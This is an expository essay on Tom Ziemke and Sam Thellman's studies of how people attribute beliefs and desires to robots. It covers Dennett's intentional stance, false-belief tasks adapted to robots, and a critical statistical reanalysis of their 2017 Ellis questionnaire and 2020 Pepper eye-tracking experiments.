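# Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman on attributing mental states to robots

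## The intentional stance and four questions about robot minds

People often explain what a robot does by what it knows, wants or intends. They might say that a robot vacuum cleaner turns round at the top of the stairs because it "knows" there is a drop, or that a driverless car waits because it "wants" to let someone cross. Psychologists call this mental state attribution. Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman study how people use such attributions to make sense of robots, and whether this helps them predict what a robot will do next. Ziemke has been professor of cognitive systems at Linköping University in Sweden since 2016. Thellman wrote a doctoral thesis in Ziemke's lab and is now an assistant professor at the same university.

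Philosophers use the term "intentional states" for mental states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief that it is raining is about the weather. The term is awkward in English because an intention is only one kind of intentional state.

### Dennett's three stances

Ziemke and Thellman take their framework from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

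A player who takes the physical stance starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, tracing the energy through the circuits to predict the move. This would work in principle, but it involves too many variables to calculate in practice. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

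From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware and predicts the computer's moves from its program, assuming that every part does its job. Most people treat an alarm clock this way. They expect it to ring at the set time and do not care whether it runs on a spring or a battery. By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

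The intentional stance is the remaining strategy. The player treats the machine as a rational opponent with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett (1981) later described this as a procedure in *True Believers*. One first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, one predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. As a working rule, one assumes that the agent believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the agent came by it.

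Dennett admitted that predictions of this kind are precarious. They fail if the program plays badly, if the player misjudges what information it has, or if the player is too weak to find the best move. But even a poor player can use the stance to narrow the possibilities, since in most positions only a few of the many legal moves are worth considering. In 1971 Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because a player who speaks of its beliefs and one who speaks of its "information-store" do the same calculation and arrive at the same prediction.

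One can take the intentional stance toward anything, however, which makes it easy to dismiss as empty. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. If we assume that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put, but everybody knew that already.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, imagine someone who predicts that a thermostat will warm the room in the morning because it wants to keep the temperature at 73 degrees and knows that the room has cooled overnight. The prediction is correct, but so is the simpler prediction that the heating comes on when the temperature drops below 73, and talk of wanting and knowing adds nothing to it. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already discussed the example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he ascribed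 to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal. He insisted, partly to provoke, that this was legitimate, but he called it unnecessary because people can understand a thermostat without it. He expected ascribing mental qualities to be most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely.

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) argued that robots in traffic and other everyday settings will often be difficult or impossible to predict from their design, so the people around them will have little but the intentional stance to rely on. This is plausible, but complexity alone does not establish it. A robot may run on software that no bystander could follow and still behave with a regularity that any bystander can learn, such as always stopping at the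 kerb. Bystanders could then predict its behavior as they would an alarm clock's, without attributing mental states to it.

### Moving triangles

People adopt the intentional stance with very little encouragement, whether or not it helps. The classic demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened.

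One of the 34 described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. All the others described the actions of living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, quarrelsome, a bully or something similar.

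Thellman and Ziemke use Heider and Simmel's experiment to show that a person can attribute mental states without believing that anything has them. Participants described cardboard triangles as if they had minds. Heider and Simmel did not ask whether participants believed the triangles had minds, but it would be strange to take their answers as evidence that they did. Thellman and Ziemke make the same point with Donald Duck, since any viewer understands that he is angry at two thieving chipmunks without thinking that he exists.

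The experiment provides less evidence about prediction, because Heider and Simmel asked participants to tell and interpret a story they had already watched, and never asked what the triangle would do next. Still, their own account of the film hints that describing the shapes as agents is useful. They wrote that the big triangle "chases" the others and that the two triangles "fight", and explained that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

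### Three terms that are easy to mix up

By 2019, researchers had done a good deal of work on whether people take the intentional stance toward robots. Thellman and Ziemke thought much of this work conflated three ideas, which they separated using a distinction by the psychologists Griffin and Baron-Cohen.

Folk psychology is the broadest of these concepts. It covers all the everyday ideas about minds that people use to make sense of themselves and others, including ideas about beliefs, desires, pains, moods and character, and rules of thumb such as that tired people are irritable. The common belief that robots have no minds is also part of folk psychology. Theory of mind is narrower. It is the ability to attribute a particular individual's behaviour, including one's own, to underlying mental states, above all beliefs and desires that one takes to be its causes. The intentional stance is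 the strategy of using those beliefs and desires to predict what a particular individual will do. Dennett compared it to a craft, which he distinguished from the theory people offer when they talk about it.

People outside robotics also often confuse the intentional stance with folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists "the intentional stance" as another name for folk psychology. The confusion is harmless for many purposes, but it matters with robots because someone can hold the folk-psychological view that robots are mindless and still take the intentional stance toward one.

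### Four questions about one robot

Suppose an office has a robot that fetches cups. It rolls up to the left-hand cupboard, and Maria, who works there, says it wants a cup and thinks the cups are in there. Thellman and Ziemke's four questions all apply to this scene.

The reality question is whether the robot has a mind, and so whether it really has thoughts about cups. Maria's remark is not evidence either way. Knowing the answer also wouldn't help anyone predict how Maria will behave, since people act on what they believe. Thellman and Ziemke borrow an example from Heider, in which a man believes that the lines in his palm foretell his future. Explaining what he does requires taking that belief into account, even though it is false.

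The belief question is whether Maria thinks the robot has a mind. She may well not, and she can make her remark without believing it, just as she can follow a cartoon without believing that Donald Duck exists. Thellman and Ziemke also held that her opinion makes no apparent difference to how she predicts the robot's behavior, a claim they returned to in their 2026 pilot study.

The attribution question is what kinds of mental states Maria ascribes to the robot. So far she has ascribed a desire and a belief to it, but she might not be willing to say that it enjoys its work. Thellman and Ziemke distrust asking her directly, because she may hear "Does the robot know where the cups are?" as a question about reality and answer no, even though she has just said that it thinks they are on the left. They cite experiments by Fiala and colleagues in which people given a choice of wordings preferred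 to say that a robot had "identified the location" of a box, which doesn't imply a mind, rather than that it "knew" where the box was.

The usefulness question is whether attributing mental states to the robot helps Maria predict what it will do. Does she get its next move right more often if she thinks of it as wanting a cup and having a belief about the cupboard? Thellman and Ziemke call this "the intentional stance question" and regard it as the central one.

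Ziemke and Thellman give several examples of researchers who mistook one question for another. In 2012 Chaminade and colleagues scanned people's brains during games of rock-paper-scissors and concluded that the players did not take the intentional stance toward a robot opponent. They based this partly on having manipulated what the players believed about the opponent's nature. But that manipulation only addresses whether players believe the opponent has intentions. A player who believes it has none may still think "it has lost twice with scissors, so it will want to change", which attributes a mental state to the robot. The brain scans may have picked up a real difference between the two conditions, but without further argument, they don't show that players who disbelieved in the robot's mind also failed to attribute one to it.

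The distinction between reality and usefulness is more contentious, and Dennett himself would not fully separate the two. In *True Believers* he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. If he is right, someone who showed that the stance works very well on a robot would have come close to showing that the robot has beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke respond in a footnote that one can accept Dennett's account of what the stance does in social life while rejecting his account of what beliefs are. That seems good enough for an experimenter, who can count Maria's correct predictions without first deciding what a belief is.

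### A test for usefulness

Counting them is not quite sufficient, though, because Maria might predict the robot correctly for reasons that have nothing to do with its supposed beliefs. To rule this out, Thellman and Ziemke turned to a method from child psychology, the false-belief task. Dennett sketched the idea in 1978, in a comment on a paper about chimpanzees, and Wimmer and Perner made an experiment of it in 1983. Leslie (2000) describes the best-known version:

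1. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves.
2. While she is away, Ann takes the marble out and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back for her marble. The experimenter asks the child where she will look.

The right answer is the basket. To answer correctly, the child has to combine Sally's desire for the marble with her now false belief about where it is. A child who goes by where the marble really is will say the box.

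The office robot can take Sally's place. It registers that the last clean cup is in the left-hand cupboard, then goes to recharge. While it is away, Maria sees a colleague move the cup to the right-hand cupboard. If she predicts that the robot will go to the left-hand cupboard, she has apparently reasoned from what the robot believes, since the cup is now on the right.

Without the colleague, the cup stays where it was, the robot's belief is true, and Maria again predicts that the robot will go to the left. Her success now shows very little, because she may have thought about what the robot believes or only that a cup-fetching robot goes where the cup is. Thellman and Ziemke quote the psychologists Chris and Uta Frith, who point out that with a true belief, "the belief coincides with reality", so it is hard for an observer to tell whether the prediction came from the belief or from reality.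 Dennett's working rule makes the problem worse, since by that rule most of the beliefs that people attribute are true. A test therefore has to use a case where the belief and the facts differ.

Thellman and Ziemke derive from this a criterion for any study of how useful the intentional stance is. Researchers must measure people's predictions of the robot's behavior and be able to infer reliably that those predictions stem from a specific mental state people have attributed to it. Ratings of how clever or friendly a robot seems do not meet the criterion, nor does a questionnaire about whether it has intentions.

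Thellman and Ziemke go too far when they write that a participant's wrong prediction in a false-belief task can be attributed directly to a failure to ascribe the false belief. Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that the task is hard for other reasons as well: the child must follow two characters through a story, realise that one of them, Sally, could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. Correct answers may not show that a child ascribed the false belief either. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments by the psychologist Fabricius with a third, empty box. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one stays empty throughout. Asked where Maxi will look, young children chose blue half the time and red half the time. They seem to have understood only that Maxi would go to an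 empty box, a guess that is always right when there are just two boxes.

Adults will rarely misunderstand the story, and a third cupboard would deal with lucky guesses. With robots there is another loophole, because Maria might expect the robot to go to the left-hand cupboard on the assumption that it stores the cup's last recorded position and drives there. It is unclear whether she has then attributed a false belief or made a prediction from the design stance. Dennett would answer that it makes no difference what she calls it, and Thellman and Ziemke quote him to that effect when they discuss how experimenters should word their questions. That is a fair reply about wording, but their own criterion requires the attribution of a specific mental state, and Maria's correct answer does not by itself show that she attributed one.

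For researchers who fear that the question itself gives people the idea that the robot has a mind, Thellman and Ziemke suggest measures that need no question, such as reaction times or where people look before the robot moves. Sciutti and colleagues measured gaze in 2013 and found that people looked at the goal of a robot's action before the robot carried it out. Thellman and Ziemke cite this as one of the very few earlier studies to measure prediction, but they consider gaze a weaker test than a false-belief task because researchers cannot always tell an anticipatory glance from any other.

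Thellman and Ziemke took it as beyond dispute that people adopt the intentional stance toward robots, but wrote in 2019 that the stance's usefulness "remains largely unassessed". Other researchers had measured brain activity, trust in a self-driving car, and judgements of whether a robot acted on purpose. Thellman and Ziemke counted their own 2017 experiment among the studies that had not examined how people's ideas about robots affect their predictions.

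## The 2017 experiment and the 2022 review of what people attribute to robots

The 2017 experiment tested whether people judge a robot's behaviour as they would judge the same behaviour in a person. Thellman and colleagues gave 90 university students a questionnaire with eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43.

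The students saw each picture with a caption describing what Ellis was doing. Four captions described something good: Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests, or is happy to be in the kitchen. In the other four, Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass, or is frustrated over cooking.

The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional each behaviour was, how much control Ellis had over it, and how desirable it was. They then rated how plausible they found seven causes: a conscious goal, an action, the outcome of an action, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, and a feature of Ellis's surroundings. Thellman and colleagues took this list from a model of how people explain human behaviour.

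The average ratings of intentionality were almost identical, at 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Students rated the person as having somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08), but the difference of 0.26 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions. Overall ratings of desirability did not differ significantly.

For the causes, Thellman and colleagues reported no significant difference between person and robot in 46 of 58 comparisons. Seven causes and eight behaviours make only 56 comparisons, which matches the 56 cells in their table. There is an error somewhere, but the proportion is about four in five either way. Nine of the 12 significant differences concerned goals and dispositions. The researchers concluded that the students had taken a "very similar" intentional stance toward robot and person.

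### Did the robot mean to break the glass?

The paper contradicts itself on whether students rated bad behaviours as more intentional in the robot or in the person. In the results section, Thellman and colleagues write that students rated three of the four (the burnt cake, the broken glass and the frustration) as less intentional in the robot. In the discussion, they write that the robot received the higher ratings in three of the four cases, and they suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans.

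The averages show that the discussion section reports the direction of the difference correctly. Good behaviours scored 5.40 for the person and 5.00 for the robot. Half of the behaviours were good and half bad, so the overall averages of 4.14 and 4.16 imply that bad behaviours scored about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the robot. The results section could be correct only if students had found the robot's lie far more intentional than the person's. Their ratings of goals make that very unlikely. They rated a conscious goal as a slightly less plausible cause of the lie for the robot than for the person (5.4 against 5.8), but as a more plausible cause of the robot's burnt cake (2.3 against 1.4), broken glass (2.5 against 1.6) and frustration (about 3.8 against 2.2).

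Students judged the robot's good behaviour less intentional than the person's, but its bad behaviour more intentional on average. These differences cancel out, so the overall averages are nearly identical.

Malevolence is a poor explanation for this. A rating of 2.3 means students thought the robot probably did not burn the cake on purpose, and lying, the only clearly deliberate wrong among the eight behaviours, does not fit the pattern. Students also thought the robot had much less control over its lie than the person had (by 0.84 standard deviations). They may instead have distinguished less sharply between what the robot did on purpose and what happened to it. Some may have been unsure what "intentional" means for a robot, or thought that a robot does everything because of its program. Either would pull the ratings toward the middle of the scale.

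### How similar is "very similar"?

Finding no significant difference between two things does not show that they are the same. With groups of 47 and 43, an experiment will detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations slightly less than half the time. The 12 differences that Thellman and colleagues found were all between 0.48 and 0.68 standard deviations, partly because much smaller ones could not have reached significance. To show that the judgements were equivalent, they would have needed to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the true difference was smaller.

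The 12 differences are not secure either. With 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about three would come out significant by chance even if the person and the robot did not differ. Thellman and colleagues did not correct for this. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With groups of this size, a difference would then have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, and none of the 12 is that large.

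Still, the differences are too consistent to dismiss as chance. Students rated a disposition as a more plausible cause for the person than for the robot in all eight behaviours, significantly so in five. They rated features of the surroundings as more plausible for the robot in seven behaviours and equally plausible in the eighth. The same students rated all eight behaviours, so the results are not independent, but they suggest that people use character more to explain a person's behaviour than a robot's, and circumstances more to explain a robot's. Thellman and colleagues note that the Swedish word they used for "disposition", *personlighetsegenskap*, can also mean "personality trait", so students may simply have been reluctant to give a robot a personality.

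An appendix to the paper gives another reason for doubt. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people's concept of intentional behaviour may have similar components for humans and robots, such as desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. If so, ratings of intentionality and of goals should correlate about equally strongly for both. The correlation was 0.79 for the person but only 0.53 for the robot. Noisier answers about the robot could explain some of that gap. The questionnaire did not ask about belief, skill or awareness, so it provides little evidence about most of the proposed components.

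### What the agreement figures measure

Thellman and colleagues also report that students agreed with each other almost perfectly. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the robot's intentionality and 0.99 for the person's. The researchers took this to mean that students were "highly confident" in interpreting the robot as an intentional system.

These figures describe the average over all the raters in a group. When 43 people's ratings are averaged, individual quirks largely cancel out, so the average can be very dependable even if any two people disagree a good deal. The Spearman-Brown formula recovers the agreement for a single rater, which the paper does not report. If *R* is the figure for the average of *k* raters, the figure for one rater is

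*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *R*)

For the robot's intentionality this gives 0.97 / (43 − 42 × 0.97), or about 0.43. The same calculation for the other ratings gives these approximate values:

| Rating | Person, average of 47 | Robot, average of 43 | Person, single rater | Robot, single rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Under Ellis's control | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
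| Desirable | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The single-rater values are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they show a much wider gap between the person and the robot. Individual students hardly agreed on whether the robot controlled its behaviour. Agreement also wouldn't show that the students were confident, because people can make the same guess while being unsure of it.

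### What the captions had already told the students

A more basic problem with the design is that three of the eight captions already attributed mental states to the robot, describing Ellis as lying, happy or frustrated. Students then rated how plausible certain causes were, and the list had no option such as "its program" or "a fault in its arm". They could give every cause a low rating, but they could not offer a mechanical explanation instead.

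It is also hard to know how much the pictures mattered. Thellman and colleagues added them because they feared that students who read only "Ellis burns the cake" would imagine a person. One student in the robot group reported doing so anyway, and the researchers excluded that student's answers. Others may also have imagined a person, to a lesser degree, without mentioning it.

The students in the 2017 experiment saw only still pictures of a robot. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behaviour and the way researchers framed it affected how much people saw it as having a mind in virtual settings, but not in real ones. Thellman and colleagues called their method simple and planned to move on to films and live encounters. They also wanted to study automated cars, which have no human-like body to encourage comparison with a person.

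### A choice between mind and mechanism

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues offered people the mechanical explanation that the Ellis questionnaire lacked. Their InStance questionnaire has 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story has a slider below it, between a mental description and a mechanical one. In one story, iCub leans toward an opponent's cards while the opponent looks away, and the two descriptions are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

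The 106 Italian-speaking participants averaged 40.73 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people lean toward mechanical explanations but sometimes take the intentional stance. Their statistical support for people sometimes taking the intentional stance is weak, because they tested whether the average differed from 0. It could only have been 0 if every participant had moved the slider to the mechanical end for every story. The variation between stories is better evidence, since their averages ranged from 10 to 78.

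Marchesi and colleagues also reported no differences between stories in which iCub is alone and stories in which it interacts with people. They based this on an analysis of which answers tend to go together, not which stories score higher. In their table, the 11 stories with one person average about 54, and the 21 without a person average about 35. A person's presence may have made iCub seem more like an agent, though the descriptions also differed from story to story, and the two stories with two people scored only about 29.

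InStance cannot show whether people treat robots as they treat humans, because it has no workable comparison with a person. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human in iCub's place, participants found the task very strange, since mechanical explanations such as motor calibration don't make sense for a person's movements. The Ellis questionnaire allows a comparison with a person but doesn't offer a mechanical alternative.

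Marchesi and colleagues write that participants in the 2017 experiment rated their confidence, and were less confident about the robot. The questionnaire had no question about confidence. Marchesi and colleagues seem to have mistaken the agreement figures for confidence ratings, perhaps because Thellman and colleagues had interpreted agreement that way.

### The review of 155 studies

In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies from several disciplines.

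They found that researchers use many different terms for mental state attribution, among them "mentalizing", "mind perception" and "theory of mind", but mostly use them in the same way. This is more reassuring than Thellman and Ziemke's complaint three years earlier that much of the field conflated distinct ideas, but both can be true, because researchers can use terms in the same way and still conflate ideas worth separating. By contrast, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), written by experts from various disciplines, describes the terminology as inconsistent and recommends a shared set of concepts, though it covers mental state attribution in general rather than to robots specifically.

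According to the review, people's readiness to attribute mental states depends on their age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. Behaviour can matter even when the machine looks nothing like a person. In a 2007 experiment, Terada and colleagues described Dennett's three stances to participants and asked which they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. They preferred the intentional stance more when the wheelchair reacted to its surroundings than when it moved in a regular cycle.

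Thellman and colleagues also found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. They add that this order seems to depend on whether there is socially interactive behaviour, which may explain why the robot and the human came out nearly level in the 2017 experiment. Ellis bakes for dinner guests, takes their tips and tells lies, and a robot that does such things may close much of the gap. The higher InStance scores for stories with one person fit this explanation. The captions may also have closed the gap by telling students what was in Ellis's mind.

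### When answers and behaviour disagree

The review also found that studies can reach conflicting results depending on whether they use people's own reports or measurements of their behaviour or brain activity.

The rock-paper-scissors experiment by Chaminade and colleagues produced mixed results. Two brain regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded only to a human opponent. Other areas responded most strongly to the human, less to a robot and least to an opponent that played at random. Taken alone, the first result suggests that people do not treat robots as having minds. The second looks much like the order in the review.

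People's reports may understate or overstate how far they attribute mental states to robots. Like Maria, people may mistake a question about attribution for one about whether robots really have minds. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) found widely differing views on that second question in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri, a co-author of that study, adds in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026) that people may be embarrassed to look naive in front of the experimenter. Conversely, a questionnaire that supplies mental descriptions may lead people to endorse attributions they would not have made unprompted.

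Brain and gaze measurements avoid these problems but are harder to interpret. In a 2012 study, Wiese and colleagues found that people followed a robot's gaze more when they had been led to see it as an intentional system, for instance by being told that a human controlled it. As Datteri points out, such instructions only make people more likely to take the intentional stance, and the researchers did not check whether participants had done so.

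Later experiments suggest that the two kinds of evidence may differ because they measure different things. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) had people watch a robot demonstrate second-order reasoning (reasoning about what someone thinks about another's thoughts). This changed which mental states people explicitly attributed to the robot, but not how they behaved toward it in a game. *Pay Them No Mind* (2021), a study of robot abuse, found that people who explicitly attributed a mind to a robot were no less likely to mistreat it. If attribution can change without behaviour changing, researchers cannot use a questionnaire to predict how people will act around a robot.

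### Mental states without rationality

Datteri also objects more generally that researchers have tested only whether people attribute beliefs and desires to robots, not whether they expect robots to act rationally on them, as Dennett's intentional stance requires. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat has attributed a desire to it, but has not shown whether they expect it to pursue that desire rationally.

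Datteri gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Two people both think that it wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes that it will do whatever is most rational given that desire and belief. The other assumes a simpler rule, that when the robot wants to recharge, it turns toward the room where it believes the docking station is. Both predict that it will turn toward the kitchen, but only the first has taken the intentional stance. Datteri suggests calling the second strategy a "mentalistic design stance", since it combines beliefs and desires with the assumption that the robot works like a mechanism.

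The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the owner installs a second docking station in the hall, closer to the robot, and the robot detects it. Someone who thinks the robot is rational will expect it to use the nearer one, but someone relying only on the rule about rooms can't predict which it will use. Datteri makes the same point about a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Even if she thinks the car wants to avoid hurting her, she won't step out expecting it to stop unless she also trusts it to act on that wish.

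The objection clearly applies to InStance and to the Ellis questionnaire, neither of which asks what the robot will do next. It is also relevant to the example of the office robot that goes back to the left-hand cupboard for a cup that is no longer there. Maria can predict this by thinking that the robot believes the cup is on the left and always drives to where it believes the cup is. She then attributes a false belief without assuming that the robot is rational, so a false-belief task can show that someone attributes mental states without showing that they take the whole intentional stance.

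Datteri is less persuasive when he suggests that ordinary people may well use the mentalistic design stance. His main reason for expecting this is that people know robots are designed and mechanical. But no experiment yet shows that anyone thinks this way, and he acknowledges that the question is empirical. He asks whether researchers could test the idea with robots by adapting a task from a 1995 study of infants by Gergely and colleagues. Gergely's team repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. When they removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised to see the ball take the familiar curved path than to see it go straight, apparently because the detour no longer made sense. Other infants had seen the same curved path from the start with nothing in the way, so the researchers could separate an expectation of rational action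 from familiarity with the movement.

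## The 2020 experiments on what people think a robot sees and hears

The second docking station in Datteri's example should change the owner's prediction only if she knows that the vacuum cleaner has detected it. People often don't know what a robot has detected. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argued that this is a significant, difficult and unique problem for social robotics. A perceptual belief is what an agent knows or believes about its surroundings through perception. The perceptual belief problem is the difficulty of judging what a robot knows without knowing what it can perceive.

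The problem makes a robot's behaviour harder to predict, because Dennett's strategy requires working out what the robot ought to believe, and that takes some idea of what its sensors register. A pedestrian who thinks an approaching robot has noticed her will expect it to go round her, and she may be wrong. The problem also makes conversation harder. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, point out that a robot explaining its behaviour has to refer to objects in terms that people can identify, although it perceives them differently.

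The problem is difficult because robots' senses vary widely and their looks are a poor guide to them. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, has two large eyes in a human-like face, but *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) gives its horizontal field of view as 54.4 degrees, compared with more than 180 for a person. Other robots may sense things that people cannot. The problem might be peculiar to robots, because other people have senses much like one's own and a chatbot does not share a room with its user.

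Thellman and Ziemke want designers to shape interactions so that people can tell what a robot knows, and they want researchers to find out when and why people get it wrong. People might learn a robot's abilities by watching it, or they might need outside help, such as a written description. Thellman and Ziemke call another kind of help "white-cane" solutions, presumably because a robot could carry a visible sign of its limits, just as a white cane shows others that its owner cannot see well.

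### A ball behind a curtain

In *Do You See What I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested people's judgements of a robot's perceptual beliefs in four experiments with 155 participants.

Participants watched a video of Pepper with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter puts a ball in the basket on the viewer's left, draws a curtain in front of the robot and silently moves the ball to the basket on the right. Pepper then has to point to where the ball is. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of Pepper's arms before the robot moved. As in other false-belief tasks, a glance to the left suggests that the participant thinks the robot didn't notice the ball being moved.

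In the first experiment, 30 participants saw a blackout curtain and another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. With the blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm looked left (p = .022). With the transparent curtain, 4 of the 10 who glanced at an arm did, which is close to chance (p = .754).

Thellman and Ziemke concluded that people tend to assume a robot's senses are like their own, which would make a robot with different senses harder to predict. If Pepper had been able to see through the blackout curtain, most participants would have been wrong. But an ordinary camera can't see through a blackout curtain either, so participants may not have been thinking of human eyes.

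The transparent curtain is a better test of the conclusion, and the result does not support it. People who assume that Pepper sees as they do should have looked right, and only 6 out of 10 did. Thellman and Ziemke took the near-even split as a sign that people were very unsure what the robot could see. It could also have come from ten people who were each quite sure but disagreed. With so few glances, the 95% confidence interval for the share looking left runs from about 12% to 74%.

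The curtain seems to have made a difference. Thellman and Ziemke tested each group against chance, but comparing the two groups directly with Fisher's exact test gives p = .04. This is modest evidence that participants considered what the robot could see and did not simply favour one side. But none of the videos showed a person behind the curtain, so the experiment cannot show that people find robots harder to predict than other people.

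### How good are the glances as evidence?

On average, only 38% of participants glanced at an arm per trial. Thellman and Ziemke had planned for about 30 observations per condition and got between 8 and 16 in most trials. They acknowledge they could have missed a small or medium effect with the transparent curtain. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, and the people who glanced at an arm may have differed from those who didn't.

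The method comes from studies of infants and adults that other researchers have struggled to repeat. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to replicate a well-known 2007 result with young children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried again with 160 two-year-olds, helped by two of the original researchers, and found no evidence that the children anticipated what the agent would do. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* (2021) cites nine reports of failed replications of such looking tasks. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, explain that such failures could mean either that people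 do not automatically track beliefs or that they do but the method often misses it.

The measure did work in the warm-up trials with Pepper. Of the people who glanced at an arm, 20 of 22 in the first experiment and all 12 in the second looked at the correct one. So when participants did look, they seem to have looked where they expected the robot to point. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020), which used the Sally and Ann story with a robot as the protagonist, also provides some evidence of uncertainty.

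Pepper appeared only on video and had no working vision, so a "correct" prediction was one that matched what Thellman and Ziemke had decided the robot could see. They expect the results to carry over to live encounters because a large analysis of false-belief studies found that it matters little whether the protagonist is a doll, a filmed person or someone in the room. But that analysis was about children's developing ability to reason about beliefs, and a child watching Sally leave the room knows that she can't see the marble being moved, whereas people are unsure what a robot can see. Currie, Wykowska and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Meets The Eye*, also note that studies using robots on screens leave it unclear how a robot's responses to people affect whether they take its perspective.

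### Could the robot hear the ball?

The second experiment used the blackout curtain again, with 30 new participants, but now the containers made distinctive sounds when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain could have told from the sounds where the ball went. According to Thellman and Ziemke, a glance to the left would mean that the participant thought Pepper could not do this, and a glance to the right would mean that they thought it could.

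They report that all eight people who glanced at an arm looked left (p = .008). They conclude that participants thought the robot could hear where the ball went, but their own explanation implies the opposite. Either "left" is a mistake for "right", or the conclusion is wrong.

In the fourth experiment, 33 people watched the blackout, transparent and noisy videos without being told what the robot could perceive, and made 16 correct predictions out of 36. A prediction counted as correct if it matched a robot that could see through the blackout curtain, could not see through the transparent one and could not locate the ball by sound. If there were 12 glances per video and people judged the curtains as in the first experiment, about two glances would have been correct with the blackout curtain and five with the transparent one. The remaining nine or so correct glances would have come from the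 noisy video, which would mean that most people thought the robot could not locate the ball by sound.

This suggests that the word "left" is correct and the conclusion is wrong, but it does not prove this, because the number of glances may have differed between videos, and people who had already watched two videos may have judged the third differently. The original data, which Thellman (2020) has deposited under the paper's title, should show which way the eight people looked.

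The answer matters because Thellman and Ziemke rely on this experiment in particular to argue that people's human-centred assumptions are strong. If all eight people looked left, they did not credit Pepper with human-like hearing. The sounds may have made no difference to them, since most people who saw the blackout curtain without the sounds also looked left.

### Learning what the robot can see

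The third experiment continued with the participants from the first. They watched the robot answer and then saw four more trials. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the right basket for the ball, as if it could see through the curtain, and the robot behind the transparent curtain always pointed to the wrong one. The share of correct predictions was 26% in the first trial and 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% in the next four.

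Thellman and Ziemke describe this as people gradually "tuning in" to the robot's abilities. They found a significant upward trend (p = .003), but most of the improvement came after people had seen the robot answer once, with little change after the second trial. The test also treats all the glances as independent, although the same people contributed to several trials.

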